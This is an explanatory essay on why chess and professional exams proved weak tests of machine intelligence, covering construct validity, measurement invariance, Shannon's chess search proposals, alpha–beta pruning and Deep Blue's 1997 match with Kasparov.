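# Games and Exams as Tests of Machine Intelligence: Why Chess and the Bar Exam Proved Easier than Expected

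## What it means for a test to stand in for an ability

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used games and exams to test machines since the 1950s. They started with chess because its rules are exact and playing it well seemed to take thought. Quiz shows, school science papers and professional exams followed, and machines passed one after another. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. From 2023, language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, passed the bar exam used to license lawyers in the United States. We could infer a good deal about a person's mind from either achievement, but it is harder to say what we can infer about a machine. This is a measurement problem, and psychologists had terms for it by the 1950s.

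### Target abilities, proxies and benchmarks

A tester can measure height directly, but not reasoning or competence as a lawyer. For these, the tester has to use a task or score as a proxy for the target ability, which psychologists call the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates the idea with socioeconomic status, for which income is the simplest proxy. Income correctly ranks a chief executive above a barista, but it ranks an artist with a fortune and a small income far too low. Every proxy rests on an assumption about how it relates to the target, and that assumption can hold for most people but fail for some.

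A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a community of researchers must adopt it as a shared way to compare methods. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, into three parts: the target ability is mathematical reasoning over several steps, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the score counts the answers that match the key exactly. Most people outside the field care about the score only as a sign of whether the system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

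### What makes a task constrained

Chess and multiple-choice exams are very different activities, but as tests they share five features that define a constrained task. The rules are fixed, so a bishop moves the same way in every game and no examiner changes the question halfway through. The information is complete, since both players see the whole board and an exam question states the facts of the case. The answer takes a limited form, such as a legal move or a letter from A to D. Scoring is easy and exact, because checkmate or an answer key settles the result. Finally, the test can be repeated any number of times without harming a client or a patient.

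A lawyer with a new client has almost none of this. The client leaves out facts, sometimes important ones, and the lawyer has to find the context, meaning the information needed to do the work well that the task statement doesn't supply. The advice can take any form, its quality may not be clear for years, and the case happens only once.

Constraints make a test convenient. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress because they are reproducible, the same for everyone and inexpensive to run many times. Raji and colleagues recount that when the American defence research agency DARPA backed shared tasks with automatic scoring in the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation went from getting results twice a year to getting them every hour. Developers now run benchmarks throughout a model's development, and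 *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that the tests run without direct human intervention. Convenience also affects what goes into them. Of 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching and 40.0% used some multiple choice, while fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

The same features can help a machine far more than they help a person. A program that can compute its own score can practise millions of times, and if it has to choose from thirty legal moves, it can try them all.

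### The inference from people to machines

The case for testing machines with human tasks has two premises and a conclusion. Let X be the task and A the target ability.

1. People who do X well have A.
2. They have no other route to X: a person who lacks A does X badly.
3. So whatever does X well has A.

It is hard to deny that people who play chess well can think. As Chollet points out, nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it, and could have applied that ability to other things. Human abilities also occur together. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the standard classification of human cognitive abilities, in which reasoning goes along with working memory, processing speed and long-term retrieval. Someone who hears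 that a colleague reasons well expects the colleague to have these other abilities too. Freiesleben sees a risk that people will expect the same of a language model when they hear that it reasons.

The problem with the conclusion is the word "whatever", which extends it from people to machines. People have to think to play strong chess because they cannot examine millions of positions before each move or store millions of past games. These limits come from human memory and speed, not from chess itself. A machine without them may be able to play well without thinking. In that case the conclusion fails for machines, though it remains true that good human players can think.

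Chollet describes two such routes. Engineers can build their own knowledge of the task into the program, or they can give it more practice than any person could get. A thought experiment takes the second route to its limit with a large table that matches each new situation to the most similar one stored and returns the action recorded there. With enough entries, the table could master any video game, but few people would say that it thinks. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, is a less extreme, real case. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players in a restricted version of the game. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

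Exams can also mislead through what their writers leave out. Davis (2014) observes in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* that there is no point in asking a question that every candidate will get right. So physics examiners never ask whether a watermelon fits into a sandwich bag. They can assume that a student who handles the equations knows such things, but they can't assume this of a machine, and the exam gives them no way to check.

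Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, noticed that whenever a machine did something clever, critics said it wasn't thinking. This old complaint against such criticism is partly fair, since a critic who gives up the "no other route" premise only after the machine has won is changing the test once the result is known. Chollet replies that the critics still had a point, because the intelligence behind a chess program belonged to the engineers who wrote it, and the program is only the product of that intelligence. This reply works well for Deep Blue but settles much less about a machine that learns, which Chollet grants may be intelligent.

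Passing a test is evidence of an ability to the extent that a pass is more likely with the ability than without it. A person who cannot think has almost no chance of beating a grandmaster, so a person's win is close to proof that they can think. Nobody knows how likely a machine is to win without thinking until someone has looked at how it plays. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a phrase from the psychologist Paul Meehl to say that a good test puts a theory in "grave danger", meaning that the theory would probably fail if it were wrong.

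### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a candidate's exam score is r + m, where r measures reasoning and m measures recalled material. Among people, r has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. People who reason well also tend to remember more of what they study, so m equals r/2 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5.

A person's score is then 1.5r plus the noise. Its mean is 75 and its variance is 2.25 × 100 + 25 = 250, so its standard deviation is about 15.8. The covariance of score and reasoning is 150, so their correlation is 150 / (10 × 15.8), or about 0.95, which few real tests match. The best straight-line rule for estimating a person's reasoning from the score is r = 50 + 0.6 × (score − 75), and for people its typical error is about 3 points.

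Now a machine takes the exam. It reasons poorly (r = 30) but has stored a great deal (m = 80).

| Test-taker | Reasoning r | Recalled material m | Score | r according to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| Weak reasoner, typical recall | 30 | 15 | 45 | 32 |
| Strong reasoner, typical recall | 70 | 35 | 105 | 68 |
| Machine | 30 | 80 | 110 | 71 |

The rule estimates the machine's reasoning at about two standard deviations above the human average, when it is actually two below. The examiner could not have detected this error from the human data. The correlation of 0.95 is real, but it depends on r and m occurring together, as they usually do in people but not in this machine.

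### Measurement invariance

What has failed in the example is measurement invariance, the condition that a score means the same thing in two groups. Sühr and colleagues take the formal definition from the psychometrician William Meredith. If X is the score, ξ the ability, y some level of that ability and g a group, then invariance requires

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of scores. In words: among test-takers of equal ability, knowing the group should tell you nothing more about the score. In the example, people with r = 30 score around 45, give or take 5, and the machine with r = 30 scores 110.

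The score can still be useful. If a family of machines all have m = 80, their scores equal r + 80, which ranks them perfectly by reasoning, and anyone who knew about the 80 could subtract it. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can similarly rank real models reliably when the models have trained on the same data. The score can mislead when m varies from machine to machine, or when someone interprets a machine's score as if it were a person's. A failure of invariance also doesn't prove that a machine cannot reason. A score of 110 would fit r = 75 and m = 35 just as well, and you can't tell the two cases apart from the total alone.

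Researchers can check for invariance, and the clearest checks so far concern personality tests. Florian Dorner and colleagues gave a standard personality questionnaire to three language models in 2023. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits that organise human answers. A common statistic for a test's internal consistency could still look acceptable. Average scores can also mislead. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages lie near the middle of the five-point scale, and that a model which gives the same reply to every item also scores near the middle, because half the items are reverse-scored. Personality is not an ability, so these findings are not direct evidence about the bar exam, but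 they show that a human test can produce plausible scores for a model without measuring what it measures in people.

Invariance can also fail between groups of people. Some American health systems chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, on the assumption that cost reflects need. Jacobs and Wallach report that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found very different costs for Black and white patients with comparable needs, largely because their access to care differed. In the model that Obermeyer's team analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

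### Forms of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the target ability it is said to measure. It is always a matter of degree, and testers argue for it with several kinds of evidence:

- Content validity is the extent to which the tasks cover all the important parts of the target ability.
- Convergent validity is the extent to which scores agree with other, already validated measures of the same ability.
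- Discriminant validity is the extent to which scores stay unrelated to abilities that the test is not supposed to measure.
- Predictive validity is the extent to which scores forecast performance outside the test.

A test can have all of these for people and lose them when the test-taker changes. Freiesleben gives the example of contamination, in which a well-made test of reasoning may become a test of memory because the questions were in a language model's training text. Researchers now check AI benchmarks for contamination and for other failures of validity.

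For professional exams, predictive validity matters most. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), argue that a good bar exam result lets us expect a competent lawyer because, in people, the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. For AI, they write, the exam measures "only performance on the test itself". They explain the human case well, but their claim about AI goes too far, since a score can help predict a machine's other work even when it can't be interpreted as a person's would be. We can find out how much it helps by comparing machines' scores with how well they do that work.

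### Two senses of "easier than expected"

The claim that chess or the bar exam proved easier for machines than expected can mean that machines succeeded sooner than people had forecast, or that they succeeded with less ability than people had thought necessary.

Whether machines mastered chess earlier than expected depends on whose forecast is used. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. It took forty, so chess was much harder than he expected. But it happened sooner than McDermott expected. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he admitted that only the year before, he had told a class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best human players.

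Douglas Hofstadter misjudged what chess requires more than when a program would master it. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Deep Blue, recalls Hofstadter's 1979 guess that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Hofstadter had changed his mind by February 1996, when Deep Blue had taken a single game from Kasparov and The Spokesman-Review quoted him as saying that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess".

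A test can prove easier than expected in one sense but not the other. Machines succeeded at chess later than Simon had forecast, but doing so took less ability than Hofstadter had supposed. Conversely, a machine might pass a test years earlier than forecast because it had acquired the ability the testers had in mind. Each case therefore has to be judged separately on timing and ability. Judging the timing requires a dated forecast, while judging the ability requires knowing how the machine did the task and what else it could do.

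## 1949–1979: Chess is chosen as the test of thinking

Chess was a symbol of intellect long before computers could play it. In 1770 the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built a chess-playing automaton that later beat Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon, but a human player was hidden inside. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, recounts that people considered chess the height of human reasoning, and so wondered whether a machine that played it might have something like a mind. The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built the first genuine chess machine in 1914. It played only one ending, king and rook against king, in which a player can force checkmate by following explicit rules.

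### Shannon's dilemma

Nobody had such rules for the whole game, but Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, thought a computer could play it tolerably well without them. He presented his plan at an engineers' convention in March 1949 and published it a year later as *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950). He conceded that the problem might have no practical importance, but hoped that solving it would help with problems that did, such as translating languages, routing telephone calls and making logical deductions. These problems deal with things other than numbers, require something like judgement as well as trial and error, and have answers that range from good to bad instead of being simply right or wrong.

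Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess:

1. The allowed moves and the goal, checkmate, are sharply defined.
2. The problem is neither trivial nor too difficult to solve satisfactorily.
3. People generally believe that skilful play requires thinking.
4. The game proceeds in separate steps, which suits a digital computer.

All the reasons but the third are matters of convenience and would apply to many constrained tasks. The third made chess a proxy for thinking. Shannon argued from it that if a machine played skilfully, we would have to either admit that mechanised thinking is possible or narrow our concept of thinking.

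Shannon did not list a third option, which is to keep the old concept of thinking and deny that a machine has to think to find good moves. The dilemma applies only to those who believe that skilful play requires thinking. Shannon reported this belief as the general opinion without defending it, and the rest of his paper describes how a machine might play skilfully without thinking.

### How Shannon's machine would choose a move

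Chess has no dice and no hidden cards, so with best play every position is either a win for one side or a draw. In principle, a machine could find out which by following every line of play to the end and working backwards. Shannon estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 1,000<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>120</sup>. He calculated that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. (Checking 10<sup>120</sup> variations at that rate would actually take about 3 × 10<sup>106</sup> years.) He also considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every position, the chess version of Chollet's lookup table, which would need about 10<sup>43</sup> entries.

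A practical machine therefore has to stop early and judge unfinished games. Shannon proposed to do this with a formula that gives any position P a score, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each Δ means White's count minus Black's. On the right-hand side, K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M for the number of legal moves. The king gets 200 points so that losing it outweighs everything else. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop (+2), one more isolated pawn than Black (−0.5) and six more legal moves (+0.6), the score is 2.1, so White's advantage is worth about two pawns. Shannon took the piece values from ordinary chess teaching, called the 0.5 and 0.1 his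 own rough estimates, and offered the formula only as an illustration.

The machine then needs a way to use these scores when the opponent is trying to lower them. In Shannon's small example White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine positions to score. Black will choose whichever reply gives the lowest score. After Black's best reply, White's first move is worth +1, the second −7 and the third −6, so White plays the first. A losing move might lead to a splendid position if Black replied badly, but White can't count on that. If P<sub>ij</sub> is the position after White's move i and Black's reply j, White picks the i that gives

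max<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> f(P<sub>ij</sub>).

This rule is called minimax, and it extends to any depth by alternating the two steps. Search means choosing a move by working through possible continuations and scoring the positions reached. A program that searches needs to list legal moves, calculate scores with a formula and compare them, but it doesn't need a plan.

### Type A and type B

Shannon distinguished two ways to search. A type A program examines every move to a fixed depth, and he expected it to be slow and weak. Three moves by each side already produce about a billion positions, which would take over 16 minutes per turn even at one position per microsecond, a speed he thought very optimistic. The program would also stop at the wrong moments. If it stopped just after White's queen captured Black's, the formula would put White nine points ahead, although Black was about to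 recapture.

A type B program looks at fewer lines and follows them further. One function checks whether a position is quiet enough to score, so that the program doesn't stop in the middle of a series of captures. The program follows each line for at least two moves and at most ten or so. Another function rates how promising each move is, with checks and captures near the top, and the program selects moves more strictly as it searches deeper. Shannon had human players in mind when he described this approach. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move, and in one session a master considered 16 variations and 44 positions.

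Shannon's stated reason for preferring type B was that it saved work, though Ensmenger reads the choice as a preference for machines that imitate human thought. Shannon denied that he wanted to design the strategy "in our own image". He wrote that a computer should calculate more than people do, because it is fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition. But each further move multiplies the variations by a thousand, so even a little selection saves an enormous amount of work. Type B still seemed to him to rely too heavily on brute force. He also sketched a program that would recognise standard situations as a master does, though writing it would take a formidable analysis of the game. Saving work matters less as computing gets cheaper, and Shannon's paper doesn't rule out strong type A play on a fast enough machine.

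### Simon's forecast and Kronrod's fruit fly

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote one of the first chess programs, and they expected more from the game than Shannon had. They wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon repeated the claim in a 1973 article with William Chase, which Ensmenger quotes.

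They based this on a theory that people solve problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that cut a huge search down to a manageable one. A program with the right heuristics would then play well for the same reason people do, and its success would be evidence about human thinking. This argument is better than simply inferring a mind from good moves, but it only covers programs that play the way people do.

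Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years came from a 1957 talk he wrote with Newell, which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. It was one of four forecasts and included the proviso "unless the rules bar it from competition". The other three were that, within the same ten years, a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about their characteristics. Simon warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. His examples included a program that discovered proofs of theorems, another that played fair checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed counterpoint. He said several other programs could handle the rudiments of chess.

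Simon's chess forecast came true thirty years late, with Deep Blue's victory in 1997. The next year, the computer scientist William Rapaport e-mailed Simon to ask where he had published the forecast. In the exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the equivalent position he would make them again. He gave no argument beyond telling Rapaport to read the original article.

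The Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod made a more modest case for chess. Ensmenger dates it to 1965, when Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time for the game at a physics institute in Moscow. He called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. The story depends at least partly on memory, since McCarthy (1989), one of the founders of AI, credited the phrase to Kronrod "to the best of my recollection". Geneticists study drosophila, a fruit fly, because it is simple and convenient, and because what they learn from it applies to other animals. By this standard, a strong chess program has little value unless its methods work on other problems. McCarthy later complained that chess programmers had forgotten this.

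Ensmenger takes the comparison further than Kronrod probably intended. The fruit fly also steered geneticists towards some questions, such as how traits pass from parent to offspring, and away from others, such as how embryos develop. Chess, like the fruit fly, had practical attractions. Players had a standard notation, a large stock of recorded games, and an established practice of playing by post against unseen opponents. Go might have led researchers in a different direction, but few people outside Asia played it.

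### Dreyfus and Hofstadter on what chess requires

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared the forecasts with actual results in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), two years before Simon's ten-year deadline. A program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board. An IBM program had played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement in nine years seemed to be that machines now played badly on a bigger board.

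Dreyfus thought he knew why. One player, whom Newell and Simon had recorded thinking aloud, first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked out what to do about it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working out "counting out". Programs could count out, but he argued that the player had not found the rook by checking every piece in turn, because the best evidence was that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move. He also rejected the idea that the player had counted unconsciously. If unconscious counting were so fast and accurate, he reasoned, the player would have no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting instead of waiting for the best move to appear. Dreyfus concluded that a sense of the whole board, most of it at the edge of awareness, had drawn the player's attention to the rook, and that digital computers had nothing like it.

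Dreyfus mostly treated this limit on chess as a practical one, since the rules fix every possibility and a machine could in principle count them all. He contrasted chess with betting on horses. A bettor can usually rely on the horse's age, jockey and past results, but sometimes the race depends on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody can list every such fact in advance. His argument from this problem of context is much stronger than his argument about chess, and it implies that a machine could master chess without getting any closer to handling everyday situations.

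Dreyfus did not hold this position throughout the paper. He also argued that a program relying on rules of thumb would have to define its terms in a circle. To determine whether a piece is in danger, for example, it would have to consider threats that depend on which pieces are in danger. That would make the limit one of principle. He mentioned in a footnote that programs without heuristics had done at least as well as programs with them wherever the two had been compared, in chess as well as in checkers and logic. This suggested that plain counting might achieve a lot, but he expected progress only in simpler games.

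Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which is available from Daily Papert. He found Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess completely muddled. He also accused Dreyfus of failing to imagine how a particular algorithm could work and concluding that no algorithm would. The charge is fair on chess. Dreyfus had good evidence that people don't play by counting alone, and de Groot's master with his 44 positions supports him, but evidence about how people play doesn't establish what a machine needs.

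Douglas Hofstadter made a similar assumption in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), though he labelled it speculation. Dreyfus doubted that digital computers would play chess well, but Hofstadter allowed that programs might beat anyone, provided that they were "not exclusively" chess players and had general intelligence. He imagined one that would rather discuss poetry. His version turned the "no other route" premise into a forecast, which a single champion program that could only play chess would refute.

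Davis remembered finding the forecast far-fetched even in 1979, but he agreed with Hofstadter's deeper point that people can step outside a game and reason about it, for instance to work out where an opponent is weak, and that this ability makes them far more adaptable. That is a good reason to value general intelligence, but it doesn't show that a chess champion must have it.

### A program for intelligence-test questions

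Chess owed its standing as a test of intellect to tradition. Psychologists, however, had designed questions to measure intelligence, and in the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY to solve one type that is common on intelligence tests. *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* describes this work. The questions use line drawings, and the candidate has to choose which of several answer figures is related to figure C as figure B is to figure A.

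Suppose that A shows a circle inside a square and B shows the same circle beside the square. If C shows a triangle inside a pentagon, the answer is the drawing with the triangle beside the pentagon. An MIT memo by Evans describes how the program approached such problems. The program started from simple descriptions of the drawings and worked out fuller ones, which here would include one shape being inside another. It then looked for a rule that turns A into B, applied the rule to C, and modified it where necessary to reach one of the answers.

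ANALOGY found a rule and applied it to new figures, which is part of what the questions are meant to test. It was therefore closer to the target ability than a program that had stored the answers would have been. But psychologists use these puzzles because people who solve them well tend to reason well about other things too. Evans had written his program for this one class of question, so its successes were no reason to expect it to do anything else.

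### What chess skill indicates in people

Psychologists studied whether chess skill goes with intelligence well before Shannon wrote. In 1927 Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik reported that eight grandmasters did not differ from non-players in general intelligence or visuospatial memory. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, and later studies disagreed. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found that better players tend to score slightly higher on cognitive tests.

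| Ability | Average correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving new problems) | 0.24 |
| Comprehension and knowledge | 0.22 |
| Short-term memory | 0.25 |
| Processing speed | 0.24 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that reasoning scores account for about 6% of the variation in chess skill. If both follow a bell curve, the stronger of two randomly chosen players will also be the better reasoner about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the tests were grouped by content instead, those with numbers had the strongest correlation with chess skill, at 0.35, and visuospatial tests had the weakest, at 0.13, although chess looks like a visual game. For full IQ tests, the average correlation was only 0.10 and not statistically significant, but it came from just six results, and excluding one unusual group of elite young players raises it to 0.24.

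These correlations measure how differences in intelligence among players relate to differences in skill, so they don't show that people can play chess without thinking. The players also had unusually high IQs, averaging 120.5 in the five studies that reported full scores, against 100 for the general population. An earlier review by Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet had concluded that people with high cognitive ability are more drawn to chess. So you may learn something about a person's intelligence from the fact that they play chess, but little more from how well they play.

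Intelligence seems to add least to chess skill among the best players. The correlation between skill and fluid reasoning was 0.32 among young people and 0.11 among adults, and 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. This pattern fits the psychologist Anders Ericsson's argument that long practice builds skills which gradually take over from general ability. Burgoyne and colleagues caution that the effects of age and skill are hard to separate, because all the adults in these comparisons were ranked and most of the young people were not. The ranked players were also so close in strength that any correlation among them would look small. Still, practice could plausibly have this effect. Shannon noted in 1950 that a master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations and recognises them when they recur.

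## 1970–2026: Computers become the best players of chess and Go

Shannon expected the best chess to come from type B programs, which search only a few promising moves, but deeply. Many early programs did discard moves, but a program that discards a good move near the start of a line can't recover it by searching deeper. Around 1969 programmers began to let their programs examine every move instead, and McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, concedes that this made the programs play better.

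In 1980, two programs tied for first place at the world computer championship in Linz. Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, searched deeply, while Chaos was one of the few selective (Type B) programs left. Belle won the playoff convincingly. In *Computer Chess and Search*, Marsland (1991) calls this perhaps the best evidence so far that a deeper search more than makes up for knowing less about chess. One playoff can't prove that, but other programmers had similar experiences. Cray Blitz, the 1983 champion, started out as a selective program. Its programmers switched to full search when they got a faster computer, because the time saved by discarding moves had often not been worth the risk.

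### Alpha–beta pruning

Full search would have been hopeless if the program had needed to score every position, but a method called alpha–beta pruning finds the same move as minimax while skipping most of the work. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, explains the idea in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999). If a move leaves your queen open to capture, you can reject it once you find one reply that wins the queen, without checking whether your opponent has an even better one.

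In Shannon's small example, White has three moves, worth +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best reply, and Black has three replies to each. Suppose the program starts with the first move and scores all three replies. White is now guaranteed at least +1, a score called alpha (beta is the equivalent for Black). The program turns to the second move, and the first reply it tries scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or less, so the second move is worse than the first and the program can skip the other two replies. If it also tries Black's best reply to the third move first, it will have scored five positions instead of nine. But a program that examined White's moves from worst to best would have to score all nine.

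Now take a game with W moves in every position and search it to a depth of D plies, where a ply is a move by one side. Full search scores W<sup>D</sup> final positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that with perfect ordering the number falls to

W<sup>⌈D/2⌉</sup> + W<sup>⌊D/2⌋</sup> − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. For W = 30 this gives:

| Depth in plies | Final positions, full search | Final positions, best case with pruning |
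|---|---|---|
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 |
| 6 | 729,000,000 | 53,999 |
| 8 | about 6.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1,619,999 |

At one position per microsecond, searching eight plies would take more than a week without pruning and 1.6 seconds with pruning in the best case. Pruning therefore lets a program look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

The best case requires the program to try the best move first, but it can't do that reliably without already knowing which move is best. Programmers got close by having it try captures first, because a capture is often a strong reply to a bad move, and then moves that had worked elsewhere in the search. They also had the program search to one ply, then two, then three, and use each round to order the moves for the next. Marsland reports that early experimenters were surprised to find this often took less time than searching straight to the full depth.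 Good programs eventually searched trees within about 50% of the smallest possible size.

Pruning did not help programs see losses just beyond the last ply they searched. Marsland gives an example in which Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay the loss by putting pawns in the way. A program searching eight plies may give up four pawns in a row, because this pushes the queen's capture beyond its search and it scores the queen as saved. Programmers call this the horizon effect. Shannon's remedy was to keep searching until the position was quiet. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this was worth as much as four extra plies. It usually multiplied the number of positions by only two to four, whereas four ordinary plies could multiply it by a thousand.

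### Why faster computers played better chess

Each feature of a constrained task helps a program that searches. Fixed rules let it work out exactly where a move leads without playing it. Since nothing is hidden, it doesn't have to consider every hand the opponent might hold, as it would in a card game. It chooses from a list of legal moves, which keeps W near 30, whereas a lawyer drafting a letter has no such list. Checkmate settles who has won, and before then the program can estimate who is winning by counting pieces, because a player who is a rook ahead usually wins. Programmers could also run as many games as they liked, so they could test every change against the previous version.

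They had a good scale for measuring the gains, too. The Elo system rates players by their results, and if one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>),

counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, one of Belle's builders, had versions of the machine play each other in twenty-game matches. The version that searched three plies scored 4 of the 20 points against the version that searched four, a gap of about 240 rating points. Thompson's rule of thumb was 250 points for each extra ply, or 100 for each doubling of speed. The two figures agree because, with good pruning, an extra ply multiplies the work by about √30, or 5.5, which is roughly two and a half doublings.

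Each doubling of processing power raised a chess program's rating by about the same number of points, so each gain required twice as much additional computing as the last. Thompson found that the gains shrank above a rating of about 2000. Ensmenger therefore overstates the improvement when he writes that performance rose linearly with processing power. Still, computers were getting faster every year, so chess programmers could expect stronger programs without new ideas. Thompson later recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s that a program would need to search 12 or 13 plies deep to play at a world-class level.

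### Deep Blue

In 1997 Deep Blue searched about 12 plies deep. According to Hsu, it had 30 processors and 480 chess chips and examined about 200 million positions per second, or close to 40 billion per move. It followed forcing lines, in which a player has few sensible replies, to about 40 plies. It searched every move to a basic depth and then selected which lines to search further, so it wasn't a pure type A program, but it avoided the main danger of type B.

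Deep Blue's speed had not been enough to win its first match against Kasparov, in February 1996. The match was level after four games, but by then Kasparov had found the computer's weaknesses, and he won the last two games easily. Hsu compares this with a 1984 match in which the chess master David Levy beat Cray Blitz, a program of similar strength, 4–0 by exploiting typical computer weaknesses. For the rematch with Kasparov, Hsu's team prioritized chess knowledge over speed.

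*Deep Blue*, a 2002 paper by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu, is the designers' fullest account of the machine. The chips recognised about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook on an open file, and the evaluation function added up their values. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand, and a larger database summarised 700,000 recorded games. For positions with five or fewer pieces, the machine could look up the result with perfect play. Much of this is human chess knowledge in a form that a machine can use, which is why Chollet credits the engineers with the intelligence. But Hsu told a conference panel in 1991 that several rounds of changes by chess experts had failed to improve Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, and had sometimes made it worse. He preferred to have experts name the important features and to set their values statistically from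 recorded games.

Kasparov won the first game of the rematch in May 1997 and lost the second. The next three were draws. Deep Blue won the sixth in 19 moves, after a knight sacrifice from its opening book, and took the match 3½–2½. The team adjusted the values of features between games, so Kasparov's opponent changed slightly during the match. Six games are too few to show that Deep Blue was the stronger player, and IBM dismantled it before it could be tested further. But the match did show that it could compete with the world champion, and later programs clearly play better than people.

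Deep Blue's victory came later than Simon had forecast but earlier than several later forecasters expected. Marsland records a 1984 panel on when a computer would become unbeatable at chess. Monroe Newborn said five years, Tony Scherzer and Robert Hyatt said around the end of the century, and Marsland said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known". By 1991 Marsland expected the world champion to lose a 12-game match within 25 years. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) records that year's panel. On that panel Jonathan Schaeffer, another chess programmer, thought that conventional methods would remain inadequate "for a long time to come", since it was easy to set up positions that a computer couldn't handle even if it ran a thousand times faster. He was right about such positions, but they didn't come up often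 enough for Kasparov to win. McDermott had also expected a longer wait.

Hofstadter wrongly forecast that a champion chess program would have general intelligence. McDermott points out that Deep Blue couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or hold a conversation about the game it had just won.

### What people made of the victory

McDermott nevertheless thought that Deep Blue was "a little bit" intelligent. He rejected commentators' usual argument that it had no understanding because it searched blindly through millions of moves. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that aren't themselves intelligent, such as the firing of a single neuron. If a grandmaster's skill came mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, it would look like insight because the right position would simply come to mind, whereas a computer doing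 the same thing would show us every laborious comparison.

This is a good argument against judging a machine by how dull its steps look, but it doesn't show how intelligent Deep Blue was. McDermott himself judged intelligence by breadth, and Deep Blue did very badly by that standard.

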